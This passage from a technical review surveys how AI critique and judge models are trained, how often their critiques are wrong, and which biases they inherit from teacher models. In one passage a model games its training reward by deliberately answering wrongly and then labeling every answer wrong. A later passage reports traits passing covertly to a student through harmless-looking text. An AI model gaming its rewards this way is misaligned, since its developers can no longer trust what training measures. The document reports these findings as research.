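3. They keep a pair only if the better answer has the higher average score.
4. The model then improves the set of critiques. In one version it grades all ten and keeps the best two, and in the other it merges them into summaries that favor points several critiques share.
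5. Training starts with the critiques and moves gradually to the scores.

The last step minimizes

L = λ × critique loss + (1 − λ) × score loss

where λ is 1 during the first pass through the data and falls from 1 to 0.1 during the second. Yu and colleagues chose this schedule because a model benefits from repeated training on varied critiques but soon overfits when it learns scores, meaning that it memorizes the training pairs. Constant weights gave worse results, and so did training on the scores first.

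They compared Critic-RM with a standard reward model that they trained from the same Llama model on the same preferences, but without critiques. These are the accuracies on RewardBench:

| Model | Chat | Hard chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 98.3% | 74.5% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| Critic-RM, merged critiques | 98.0% | 77.0% | 88.9% | 94.5% | 89.6% |
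| Critic-RM, best two critiques | 97.5% | 79.6% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 90.5% |

More than half of the overall gain came from safety questions, and performance on ordinary chat fell slightly. The better version reached 91.0% by averaging the scores from 32 critiques per answer. Critic-RM needed only a tenth of the preference data to beat the standard model.

The critiques also improved. A small Llama model that used them to correct answers to reasoning problems got 74% right, compared with 67% with critiques from the original 70-billion-parameter model. The original model could evidently write good critiques some of the time, and training on filtered critiques made it do so more often.

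The preference filter compares average scores, so it can keep a bad critique. If the better answer averages 7.4 and the other 6.9, the filter keeps the pair, even if one of the ten critiques praised a false statement and gave the worse answer a 9. Only the model's own grading or merging can then remove that critique. Skipping the filter lowered accuracy, especially on hard chat questions, but the filter, like Auto-J's, also removes the cases the model finds hardest.

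### Keeping critiques that lead to a correct revision

A more direct check is whether a critique leads to a correct revision. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, where a strong model revises its answers using a weaker model's critiques, this is one part of the filter:

keep = (revised answer is correct) × (critique is relevant and useful)

Each part is 1 or 0, so failing either one removes the critique.

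The second part is necessary because a correct revision proves little by itself. The first answer may already have been right, since the formula doesn't require it to be wrong. The strong model may also correct its mistake on a second reading, or guess the right option on a multiple-choice question. In these cases, a generic critique like "check your reasoning" would pass the first test as easily as one that identified the error.

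Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured how much a model improves without real help. They had an 8-billion-parameter model revise its answers to writing requests, which had an average score of 72.3 on a benchmark, and changed only the feedback:

| Feedback before revision | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
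| A critique of a different answer, to another request | +0.55 |
| A critique of this answer | +2.78 |

About a third of the improvement with the right critique would have happened without any critique. A critique meant for another request made revisions somewhat worse than no feedback did, presumably because it misdirected them.

The experiments with weak critics did not include such a comparison with unaided revision, so some of their results are hard to interpret. One test used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. The rate was 77.8% without revision and 90.8% when the strong model revised each answer using the critique written for that answer. When all 16 revisions used the same critique, chosen where possible because it had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the rate was still 88.0%. Most of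 the gain may therefore come from having a second attempt. The quality of the critique mattered much more on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the rate was 83.8% without revision, 90.4% with matched critiques and 83.3% with the harmful one.

After training on the filtered critiques, the strong model answered better even without seeing a critique. Its average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, a smaller pair of models rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%, so the gain was not stable. Both cases improved the model that answers, not the one that criticizes. The same filter could select demonstrations for training a critique model, but these results don't show how well that would work.

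A weak model can still help a strong one here because it only has to suggest what to reconsider, which is easier than judging the strong model's work. *TraceForge* (2026) reports that a small critic, trained to tell genuine reasoning from generated imitations, soon learned shortcuts and gave the larger generator nothing to learn from. The critic produced only a probability, with no written feedback, which may have made shortcuts easier.

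*ProCrit* (2026), which detects sarcasm in posts with images, uses revisions to reward a critique model directly. One part of the reward depends on whether the critic scores correct answers high and wrong ones low. Another part rewards feedback only if it leads to a visible correction, so a vague remark about an answer that was already right gets no extra reward.

### How independent are these methods?

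*Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* describes a method that seems to need only mathematics questions with known answers. The model answers a question several times (the first-order rollout). If some answers are right and some wrong, the method keeps one of each, and the model later writes several critiques of both (the second-order rollout). A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and a correct verdict in a critique earns 0.7. Both rewards train the same model.

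The resulting 7-billion-parameter model judged 78.6% of answers correctly, compared with 73.8% for one trained only on critiques. It also solved 59.3% of problems, while a model trained only on answering solved 56.7%. Accuracy at judging fell to 74.9% when the answers were a random sample instead of equal numbers of right and wrong ones.

But the training began with a teacher, GPT-5, which wrote 1,885 critiques. The researchers removed those with a bad format or a wrong verdict and kept the other 1,339. They needed this step partly because the untrained base models often failed to end with a verdict in the required form. Critic-RM avoided this step by starting from a much larger model that could already follow instructions and write usable critiques.

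To reward lucky verdicts less, the researchers also tried an extra reward based on revision. When the revision is correct, a critique earns another 0.7 if it rejected the original answer, or another 0.1 if it approved that answer. Both verdicts and solutions improved. However, under the printed formula, a critique that wrongly rejects a correct answer can still earn 0.7 if the model ignores it and repeats the answer, only 0.1 less than the total reward for rightly approving it.

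The model also learned to exploit the reward when training rewarded only critiques of its own latest answers. It apparently began giving wrong answers and then labeling every answer as wrong, which made it easy to get the verdict right. Using a fixed set of answers worked better in that setting, and rewarding correct answers as well removed the advantage of answering wrongly.

Other recent methods need no teacher. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, the model writes both the answers and the critiques, and the training set includes only examples that pass a check against the known answer. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) adapts this idea to coding agents. A 4-billion-parameter model attempts each task twice, then writes four critiques and revisions of each attempt, and training uses the successful revisions. The paper also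 includes a version with a teacher, GPT-6 Luna, which writes the critiques after seeing whether the attempt succeeded.

### Which tasks have a usable check?

Even without a teacher, these methods depend on information from outside the model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that almost every new system for self-critique relies on an external signal, such as running code or consulting a solver. How much such a signal can establish depends on the task:

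| Task | Available check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic puzzles | A program finds the error | Very little |
| Mathematics with a final answer, multiple-choice science | An answer key | Whether the critique found the actual mistake |
| Code | Tests | Faults that the tests don't cover |
| Computer use | Recorded correct actions | Other valid ways to do the task |
| General chat | Human preferences | Whether the reasons are true |
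| Creative writing, research reports | None that a program can apply | Almost everything |

Writing and research reports lack such a check, so Kim and colleagues used a larger model as a judge. Their 8-billion-parameter critique model writes four critiques of an answer, and the answering model revises the answer once using each critique. A 120-billion-parameter judge then reads the answer, the critique and the revision. It scores each critique on whether it found a real weakness, whether the revision followed it, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. Reinforcement learning then trains the critique model to write critiques that score higher.

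The large model that served as judge was a worse critic than the smaller model it trained. The judge's critiques improved writing scores by 1.49 points, compared with 2.78 for the smaller model's. When the smaller model was rewarded only for better revisions, the improvement was 2.11 points, and when it was rewarded only for critiques that looked good, it was 1.90. Answering models were then trained on the revisions from each critic. In a blind comparison on 49 prompts, human judges preferred the model trained on the small critic's revisions 35 times and the one trained on the large critic's revisions 7 times.

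The large model was therefore more useful for scoring critiques than for writing them, so a developer may not need a teacher that writes better critiques than the student. But these tasks have no answer key, and training will reinforce any mistake the judge makes consistently. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 200 of the groups of four, and it chose the same best critique 89.5% of the time, although two models can agree because they share a bias. Letting the critique model judge its own critiques would remove the need for a larger model, but *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model's biases may grow when it both writes the text and decides what to keep.

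## How often are the critiques used as training data wrong?

People who checked samples of model-written critiques mostly found faults in between a tenth and a quarter of them. The samples were small, though, and the definition of a fault varied between projects. Hardly anyone has checked critiques by paid writers this way, and apparently nobody has checked critiques from forums.

### Four kinds of mistake

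Take the problem from Shepherd's guidelines again, in which Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. Suppose the answer gives 48/2 as 22 and arrives at a total of 70 instead of 72. These invented critiques each fail in a different way:

| Failure | Critique | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| False objection | "48/2 is 24. The answer also leaves out April." | The answer includes April |
| Missed main flaw | "The method is right: halve the April sales, then add the two months." | True, but the wrong division goes unmentioned |
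| Trivial remark | "The answer should write the numbers as words." | Nothing depends on it |
| Right verdict, wrong reason | "Wrong, because she sold twice as many clips in May." | The answer is wrong, but she sold half as many |

A filter that only compares each critique's verdict with the known label would remove the critique that misses the wrong division, provided that critique ends by approving the answer. The filter would keep the critiques with an invented fault or a wrong reason.

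In *CriticEval*, a benchmark for critiques, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sorted the faults in critiques written by 35 language models. The most common were overlooking errors and failing to suggest a good fix. Models also wrote worse critiques of better answers. Nearly half of the errors in high-quality answers were subtle, compared with 9% of those in low-quality answers. Missed flaws may therefore become more common in training data as the models that write the answers improve, unless the critics improve too.

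The wording of the request also affects how many errors a model finds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on 145 verified errors in manuscripts. The models detected 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify the content. A dataset built from one general request for feedback, as UltraFeedback was, may therefore miss flaws that the teacher model could have found.

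### Ways to check a critique

The simplest check is to ask people whether a critique is good. In *Digital Socrates* (2023), crowdworkers rated 92% of GPT-4's critiques of written explanations as good, but only 81% of the critiques named a type of flaw that annotators had found on their own. Some of the others may have raised valid points that the annotators missed, but people can also approve of a critique because it sounds reasonable.

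Lan and colleagues found that GPT-4's ratings of critiques correlated more closely with those of human experts when it had a human-checked reference critique to compare against. The correlation was 0.66 with the reference and 0.47 without it. The average for people was 0.79.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, made this comparison more precise by splitting each critique into the smallest points that make sense on their own. They then calculated two numbers:

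precision = true points in the critique / all points in the critique

recall = reference points that the critique covers / all points in the reference

Low precision means that the critique contains false statements. Low recall means that it leaves out things a good critique should mention.

In one example, a model reads that Kevin can move about much better than Nick because one of them is an athlete lying injured in bed. The model has to identify the injured athlete and chooses Kevin, but the correct answer is Nick. A second model, Vicuna, then writes a critique that labels the choice correct and suggests a clearer explanation. Five of the critique's seven points are true, so its precision is 71%. It covers two of the five points in the reference critique, so its recall is 40%.

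Sun and colleagues combine the two numbers into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 20/39, or about 0.51. The paper prints 10/39, apparently because the factor of 2 got lost.

The example shows a weakness of counting points. A critique loses only one point out of seven for approving a wrong answer, which is about the worst mistake it can make. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses a measure that gives a critique more credit if the reasons that match the human ones come first.

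Researchers can also test the checker by planting errors in correct text. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) does this for explanations of security flaws in software, because nobody has labeled the natural errors in them. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) instead introduces one type of error at a time into human critiques of video captions, to study how much each type matters. As with planted bugs in code, a checker that catches planted errors may still miss natural ones.

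### Errors in paid critiques

Sun and colleagues applied their method to 100 of Shepherd's paid critiques and to 200 critiques by models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Vicuna. Two postgraduate students labeled every point, and a third reviewed their work.

| | Paid people | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Points per critique | 3.3 | 8.1 |
| Precision | 87.6% | 71.9% |
| Recall | 48.7% | 53.3% |

These figures imply that a paid critique contained about 0.4 false points on average and a model's critique about 2.3. The models made more than twice as many points but covered only slightly more of the reference.

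The paid critiques had low recall even though Shepherd's reviewers could see the correct answer. The figures probably exaggerate how often people overlooked the main flaw, because recall was measured against GPT-4's critiques, which had seven points on average. In the Kevin example, one of these points is that the model should interpret the question correctly before answering. A person who names the mistake but leaves out such advice loses recall without having missed anything important.

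However, in a trial for *CriticEval*, annotators who wrote critiques from scratch sometimes missed obvious or severe problems, much as OpenAI's labelers had. Lan and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but it was one reason they had people correct GPT-4's critiques instead of writing their own.

### How much of GPT-4's work did people correct?

GPT-4 Turbo drafted *CriticEval*'s reference critiques for nine tasks, including translation, summaries, general chat, mathematics and code. Trained annotators reviewed the drafts and revised 25.22% of the critiques of single answers and 34.83% of the comparisons between two answers. Lan and colleagues inspected 5% of the results.

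Lan and colleagues gave GPT-4 the correct answers for mathematics and code, an advantage it would lack in most distillation projects. For general chat and factual questions, they urged annotators to check facts on the internet, because GPT-4 sometimes made up information or missed false statements.

The revision rates may overstate how often the critiques were wrong, because an annotator might revise a critique just to add a point or improve its wording. But Lan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's drafts influenced the annotators on open-ended tasks, so some bad critiques probably went uncorrected.

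The quality of a critique made a large difference when models used it to revise answers to mathematics and coding problems. On average, 43.7% of the revised answers were correct with human-checked critiques and 14.4% with no critique. The models' own critiques lowered the figure slightly, to 13.0%. Access to the correct answers gave the human-checked critiques an advantage, although annotators removed any direct mention of those answers.

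### Checks on training data

A few projects have inspected samples of the critiques they made for training. In *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), GPT-4o criticized answers to questions collected from the web. Its mistakes included rejecting correct steps, missing errors and explaining errors imprecisely. The critiques in *Critic-CoT* (2024) were constructed automatically and go through mathematical solutions step by step. A critique of a wrong solution passed the check only if it identified the first wrong step and why it was wrong. For *Med-CoDE* (2025), an OpenAI model compared medical answers with correct ones and described the differences. The table also includes the peer-review criticisms that GPT-5.4 rewrote for *ActReview*.

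| Critiques | Sample | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| *Med-CoDE*, with the correct answer supplied | 265 | about 91% |
| *Critic-CoT*, of correct solutions | 100 from each of two datasets | over 90% |
| *Critic-CoT*, of wrong solutions | 100 from each of two datasets | about 85% |
| *ActReview*, rewritten from human reviews | 500 | 84.8% |
| *Critique Fine-Tuning* | 50 | about 80% |

The *Critic-CoT* results differ because a critic can handle a correct solution by approving every step, but has to find and explain a specific mistake in a wrong one. A dataset with many correct solutions can therefore have a low overall error rate even if its critiques of wrong solutions are much less reliable.

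The samples are too small for fine comparisons. If 10 of 50 critiques are inaccurate, the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 33%. The projects also covered different subjects, so the table doesn't show which teacher was best.

### UltraFeedback: agreement about answers

In UltraFeedback's best-known quality check, Cui and colleagues asked three students which answer in each of 400 pairs was better, or whether the two were tied. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. The check did not examine the dataset's quarter of a million critiques.

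| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a single annotator, on average | 59.7% |
| GPT-4 with the majority of the three annotators | 68.6% |
| Two annotators with each other | 54.7% to 58.1% |
| Random choice | 33% |

GPT-4 judged which answer people prefer about as well as another student would, agreeing with individual students slightly more often than they agreed with each other. It agreed with the majority more often still, which makes sense because a vote cancels out some of the students' odd choices.

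This is weak evidence of how accurate the critiques are, because the students only compared answers and never read what GPT-4 had written about them. Two judges can prefer the same answer for different reasons, and one of the reasons can be false. Only 100 of the 400 pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the rest came from three other collections. GPT-4 also saw only one answer at a time when it wrote the training critiques, while the study measured comparisons between answers.

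Cui and colleagues also asked an expert to work out the correct answers to the reasoning problems in their evaluation. The verdicts based on those answers were close to the students' verdicts. GPT-4's verdicts included fewer ties and were less favorable to the model that Cui and colleagues had trained, probably because GPT-4 misjudged some answers.

In late 2023, Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling software, found a different problem in the dataset. It sorted the examples by score and noticed bad answers at the top that had highly negative critiques but an overall score of 10 out of 10. Argilla confirmed hundreds of such cases and narrowed the search to about 2,000 suspected ones, just under 1% of the dataset.

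In these cases the critique was apparently right and the score was wrong. A critique model trained on both would learn to criticize an answer and then give it the top score. Argilla could find these errors because the critique contradicted the score. The same search would miss cases where GPT-4 praised a false answer and gave it a high score.

### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba provide the best measurement of how often critiques reach correct verdicts for flawed reasons. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro check models' critiques against the human ones in HelpSteer3's validation set. The check found flaws in 26.10% of Gemini's own critiques that reached the correct verdict, and in 33.62% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

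Those percentages cover only the cases in which the models picked the right answer, which both did about 80% of the time on HelpSteer3. A wrong pick almost always came with a flawed critique, so roughly 39% of Gemini's critiques and 47% of Claude's were flawed across all cases.

The lower figures apply to a dataset filtered by verdict, because the filter has already removed critiques with wrong verdicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also one of the two teachers for RM-R1, and its critiques stayed in that training data if their verdicts were right. Many of those critiques may have had flawed reasons, although the rate could differ on RM-R1's questions.

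Some critiques failed because they were trivial. In one example, a model compares two messages written to a friend who has lost his job. Its criticism of one is that "I'm so sorry to hear" might sound too somber. The human critic made a much more serious complaint, that the other message dismissed the friend's feelings and told him that everything happens for a reason. Wang and colleagues present the model's verdict as correct, which is odd, because the model chose the message that the human critic objected to.

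### Can a model tell whether a critique is right?

To test how reliable such checks are, Wang and colleagues labeled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. They asked three models to do the same, first unaided and then by comparing each critique's core points with those of a human critique.

| Checking model | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with a human critique |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
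| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

GPT-4o mini did much worse than random guessing when it had no human critique to compare against, so it probably gave nearly every critique the same label. When it had one, it did as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro did without one.

Gemini improved from 36 correct judgments out of 49 to 45 with a human critique. The improvement is unlikely to be chance, but with so few examples, Gemini's true accuracy with a human critique could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. Even a checker that is wrong only 8% of the time in both directions will flag 26% of critiques as flawed when the true figure is about 21%.

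The method also assumes that the human critique is right and complete. HelpSteer3's filter favors what most annotators noticed, so a model that finds a real error they all missed may get no credit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on high-quality human critiques, and that those in HelpSteer3 may not suit people with other regional or cultural preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded its own critiques, possibly more leniently than Claude's.

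*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found the same gap between verdicts and reasons. Reviewers called 30% to 75% of a weak judge's correct rejections lucky, because the judge hadn't done the work to justify them. A stronger judge worked through the problem itself on almost every correct verdict, so the share of lucky verdicts depends a lot on the model. When judges rejected a correct answer, they typically gave a detailed argument for the rejection, for instance by deriving a rule that was slightly off. These false objections are hard to spot because they look like careful work.

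*RealCompanion* (2026) describes an audit of a dataset built from long real-world conversations. Close to a fifth of the written reasons for its labels were wrong, compared with 7 of the 1,533 reference replies that the reasons accompanied. The reasons aren't critiques, but the comparison shows that the text in a dataset can be much less accurate than its labels.

In mathematics, a correct answer may be a less reliable sign of sound reasoning than Wang and colleagues' results on competition problems suggested. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a critic model examined 195 solutions with correct answers and rejected the reasoning in 181 of them. People reviewed 20 of the critic's verdicts and agreed with them all, but the sample included only eight of these rejections. The audit shows that a correct answer can be a poor guide to the steps that led to it, but it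 doesn't measure how common bad reasoning is in geometry, because the researchers selected which solutions to include.

### Where no error rate exists

No study appears to have compared paid, forum, distilled and self-written critiques on the same answers using the same definition of an error. Sun and colleagues came closest, but they included no forum critiques, and their models were weaker than GPT-4, which was usually used to generate distilled critiques at the time.

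There seems to be no published error rate for forum critiques. Shepherd's vote filters measure how popular a reply was, and nobody has reported what share of the replies that passed were true. There is evidence of how closely HelpSteer3 annotators' ratings agreed, but no comparable check of the reasons they gave. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 random examples from UltraFeedback to study what the dataset's preference labels reward when helpfulness and safety conflict, so the accuracy of UltraFeedback's critiques remains an open question.

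There is also little evidence on newer teacher models. The figure for GPT-5.4 in *ActReview* comes from a task in which a human reviewer had already raised the objection and the authors had replied to it. Finding a flaw without that help is harder, so a model may make more mistakes when it has to write a critique from only a question and an answer.

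## What biases does a critique model inherit from its teacher?

How much harm wrong critiques do in training depends on whether they share the same bias, as well as on how common they are. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many examples, but mistakes in the same direction form a pattern that a model can learn.

Suppose a teacher compares 1,000 pairs of answers. The longer answer is better in half of them and the shorter one in the other half. Here are two possible teachers, each with 200 wrong verdicts:

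| | Random mistakes | Mistakes that favor length |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is better (500 pairs) | Picks the longer one 400 times | Picks the longer one 500 times |
| Shorter answer is better (500 pairs) | Picks the longer one 100 times | Picks the longer one 200 times |
| Total verdicts for the longer answer | 500 | 700 |

Suppose two teachers are each 80% accurate, but the first makes random mistakes while the second's mistakes all favor the longer answer. A student that can't tell which answer is better gains nothing from looking at length under the first teacher. Under the second, it can match 70% of the verdicts by always choosing the longer answer, although that answer is right only half the time. With the first teacher, chance might push the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer up to about 53% in 1,000 pairs, but hardly above 50.3% in 100,000. With the second, the share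 stays at 70% however much data is added.

In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) call a verdict biased only when it depends on something irrelevant to quality, such as length. They count overlooking a false statement as an ordinary error. But if a teacher always lacks the same fact, its errors will also consistently go in the same direction.

A critique model's bias may come from its teacher, or the model may have had it before training or picked it up from the training method. The best test is to change only the teacher, but few researchers have done this.

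### The order of two answers

When a model compares two answers, its verdict can depend on which one comes first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported this for every model it tested, including GPT-4, and most of them favored the first answer.

Newer models have much less of this bias. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs and subtracted the verdict changes that occur when a model gets the same prompt twice. The swap changed 37 of every 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both older models. For five models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, it changed at most 6.

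Other tests are less reassuring. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers containing advertising, eight models gave inconsistent verdicts an average of 31.4% of the time when the order of the answers was swapped. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset. Some of this inconsistency would occur even if the order stayed the same, but the figures suggest that order still matters when answers are long or similar in quality.

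There is some evidence that student models share this bias. *JudgeLM* (2023) describes a model that learned from GPT-4's judgments and also preferred the first answer. This is consistent with the model inheriting the bias from GPT-4, but fine-tuning can also create a bias. Lukassen and colleagues tested models that return a probability for each option instead of writing text, including two built on Qwen3.8-27B. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, and the two models built on it changed 26 and 27.

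Position bias has a cheap remedy, which is to include every training pair in both orders, as Auto-J's developers did. Zhou and colleagues measured how well such models resist misleading features:

sensitivity = correct verdicts that the feature turns wrong / all originally correct verdicts

For answer order, Auto-J's sensitivity was 15.5% and JudgeLM's was 31.5%.

### Length, format and tone

Long, well-organized answers are often better, so a model may judge answers by their length and layout instead of their quality. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), when people rated two answers as equal and a model didn't, the model chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. GPT-4o mini favored length considerably more than people did, but Qwen2.5-7B favored it slightly less.

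The newest models may instead be biased against length. All five 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalized padding, even when the padded answer was still better. A student that imitates these models' critiques might learn to object to harmless length. An emotional tone still affected the models' verdicts too, though the rewrites that added it may also have made the answers less clear.

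To test student models, Zhou and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had Gemini rewrite them, adding a misleading feature to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. The first three models below are specialized judges trained on GPT-4's judgments, and the other two are general-purpose models.

| Sensitivity to | Auto-J | Prometheus 2 | JudgeLM | Qwen2.5-7B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
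|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 73.8% | 51.2% | 59.1% | 36.2% | 11.2% |
| Attractive formatting | 61.9% | 53.2% | 35.9% | 42.2% | 22.1% |
| Specific-sounding details | 75.1% | 68.6% | 30.7% | 15.9% | 1.7% |

The specialized models did badly, but the table doesn't show why, because it includes neither GPT-4 nor the models they were built from. Auto-J's bias may come partly from the criteria that its developers, Li and colleagues, gave GPT-4. These encouraged rich detail and, for written plans, headings, bullet points and tables. In comparing two emails about Thanksgiving flights, Auto-J credits the second with more detail, "such as the arrival and departure dates", although both emails give both dates.

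As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o write plausible answers with subtle errors and a misleading feature, then trained Qwen2.5-7B to reject them:

| Training | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| None | 26.9% |
| Imitating GPT-4o's reasoning about such pairs | 26.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 12.7% |
| Both | 10.8% |
| Both, without the misleading examples | 20.7% |

Imitation barely helped, although it used only 100 examples for each type of bias. The model trained with the full method did suspiciously better on pairs with misleading features (77.4% correct) than on the original pairs (72.1%). Most of the features appeared only in worse answers during both training and testing, so the model may have learned to penalize them instead of ignoring them. Putting each feature in the better answer in half the pairs would show whether this happened.

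### Leniency

A lenient critic approves too many wrong answers. *Judging the Judges* (2024) estimated leniency by assuming that a model judges some answers correctly and guesses on the rest. It estimated that GPT-4 approved the answer in 69% of its guesses and Mistral-7B, a small open model, in 87%. JudgeLM did so in only 19%, even though it had learned from GPT-4.

A critique model therefore doesn't always inherit its teacher's leniency. UltraCM scored a wrong hotel bill 6 out of 10, but that is one example, and Auto-J tends to raise many objections. The teacher's leniency may matter less than the wording of its prompt and the mix of good and bad answers in the training data, which Prometheus's developers kept even.

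### A preference for the teacher's own answers

Models often rate their own answers too highly. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model should prefer its own answers to a weak model's, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) dealt with this problem by having eight models rank the same medical answers. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed it. Every model did this, even the ones with the weakest answers. Results on ordinary chat requests were more mixed, and *UDA* (2025) found that some models underrate themselves.

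The best evidence that a student acquires this bias comes from *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Auto-J's comparison prompts to GPT-3.5 as well, then trained one copy of Mistral-7B on each teacher's output. Each test pair contained a deliberately bad answer that GPT-4 had written to look good and a better answer from another model.

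| Teacher | Right verdicts | Right verdicts, training only on pairs where the teachers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4 | 18.2% | 18.0% |

Without this training, Mistral-7B was right 32.2% of the time. The last column matters most for critique data because both students had seen the same verdicts there, so the remaining difference must come from the critiques. Liu and colleagues report that the gap was smaller without the differing verdicts. It was on this dataset, but on a second one it grew from 6.1 to 7.3 points.

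On two standard benchmarks, GPT-4's student agreed with people slightly more often than GPT-3.5's student did, so a developer who looked only at those benchmarks would have chosen the more biased model.

The students may have favored polished writing rather than GPT-4 itself. In one failure, the trained model gave an answer credit for its vivid, knowledgeable writing and overlooked that it was off topic. Many of GPT-4's answers are written that way, but a student with this bias would make the same mistake with any polished answer.

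To reduce the bias, Liu and colleagues first dropped answer pairs without a clear difference in quality, as estimated by a separate model. GPT-3.5 then listed the severe flaws in both answers and rewrote GPT-4's critique to focus on them. The student's accuracy on the test rose from 18.2% to 27.4% with dropping pairs alone, to 33.5% with rewriting critiques alone, and to 39.1% with both. Even 39.1% is below the 50% expected from random guessing, which shows how deceptive the test answers were.

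### Gaps in knowledge

If a teacher has a fact wrong, its critiques will approve answers that repeat the mistake and reject answers that contradict it. Wang and colleagues at Meta met this problem when they used GPT-4 to grade critiques from Shepherd and other models. In one case, only Shepherd identified an error in an answer, but GPT-4 gave it a low grade and the other models high ones, evidently because GPT-4 had also failed to detect the error.

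A student of GPT-4 would have learned to approve that answer. But it is hard to test whether students inherit such gaps, because a small student usually knows less than its teacher and might have missed the error anyway. The harm from training is clearest when it overrides something the student already knew.

A reference answer can supply some of the knowledge a critique model lacks. However, *JudgeLM* reports that models judged poorly when they were trained with reference answers and then used without them, or the reverse. The training examples therefore need to match the information the model will have when it is used.

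### Traits hidden in harmless text

A student can also pick up a trait that never appears in its training text. In a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model instructed to love cats wrote only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named cats more often when asked for its favorite animal.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, repeated this with ordinary prose. They trained a student on a teacher's faithful paraphrases, and the student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal rose by up to 19 percentage points. It rose even when the texts expressed dislike for the animal. If critiques can carry traits this way, checking that each critique is true won't keep those traits out of the student.

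The effect seems fragile, though. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, and in 12.9% with an empty one.

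In both of these 2026 projects, the teacher and student were copies of the same model. The risk is therefore probably greatest when a model trains on its own critiques, as in Critic-RM, and smaller when a different kind of model learns from GPT-4. Neither project tested critiques.

### When the teacher also grades the student

If a teacher grades its own student, a bias they share can make the student look better than it is. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025, a different team from Auto-J's) measured this with models that write answers. The researchers trained pairs of students, each on a different teacher's answers, and had both teachers compare the students. If a student wins 60% of the comparisons its own teacher judges and 40% of those the other teacher judges, the average is 50%, and its own teacher's figure is 20% above that average. The paper's score is the mean of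 this excess for the two students.

The score was 23.6% for two Mistral students whose teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. It fell to 8.9% when close relatives of those teachers were the judges, and to 2.8% with more distant relatives. The score was about zero when the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the effect isn't universal.

The teachers couldn't reliably recognize their students' answers, but they still seemed to respond to familiar writing. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%. A critique that sounds like the teacher's own could benefit in the same way.

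Auto-J's results look at first like an example. GPT-4 preferred Auto-J's critiques to its own in 54.3% of cases and its own in 44.8%. Human judges preferred Auto-J's in 46.1% and GPT-4's in 36.2%. But GPT-4 called fewer than 1% of these cases a tie and people called 17.7% a tie, so the win rates aren't directly comparable. Leaving out the ties gives these shares:

| Auto-J compared with | Wins according to GPT-4 | Wins according to people |
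|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 54.8% | 56.0% |
| ChatGPT | 75.4% | 73.1% |
| Vicuna | 77.9% | 87.0% |
| WizardLM | 83.1% | 82.2% |
| LLaMA 2 Chat | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| SelFee | 94.4% | 89.2% |

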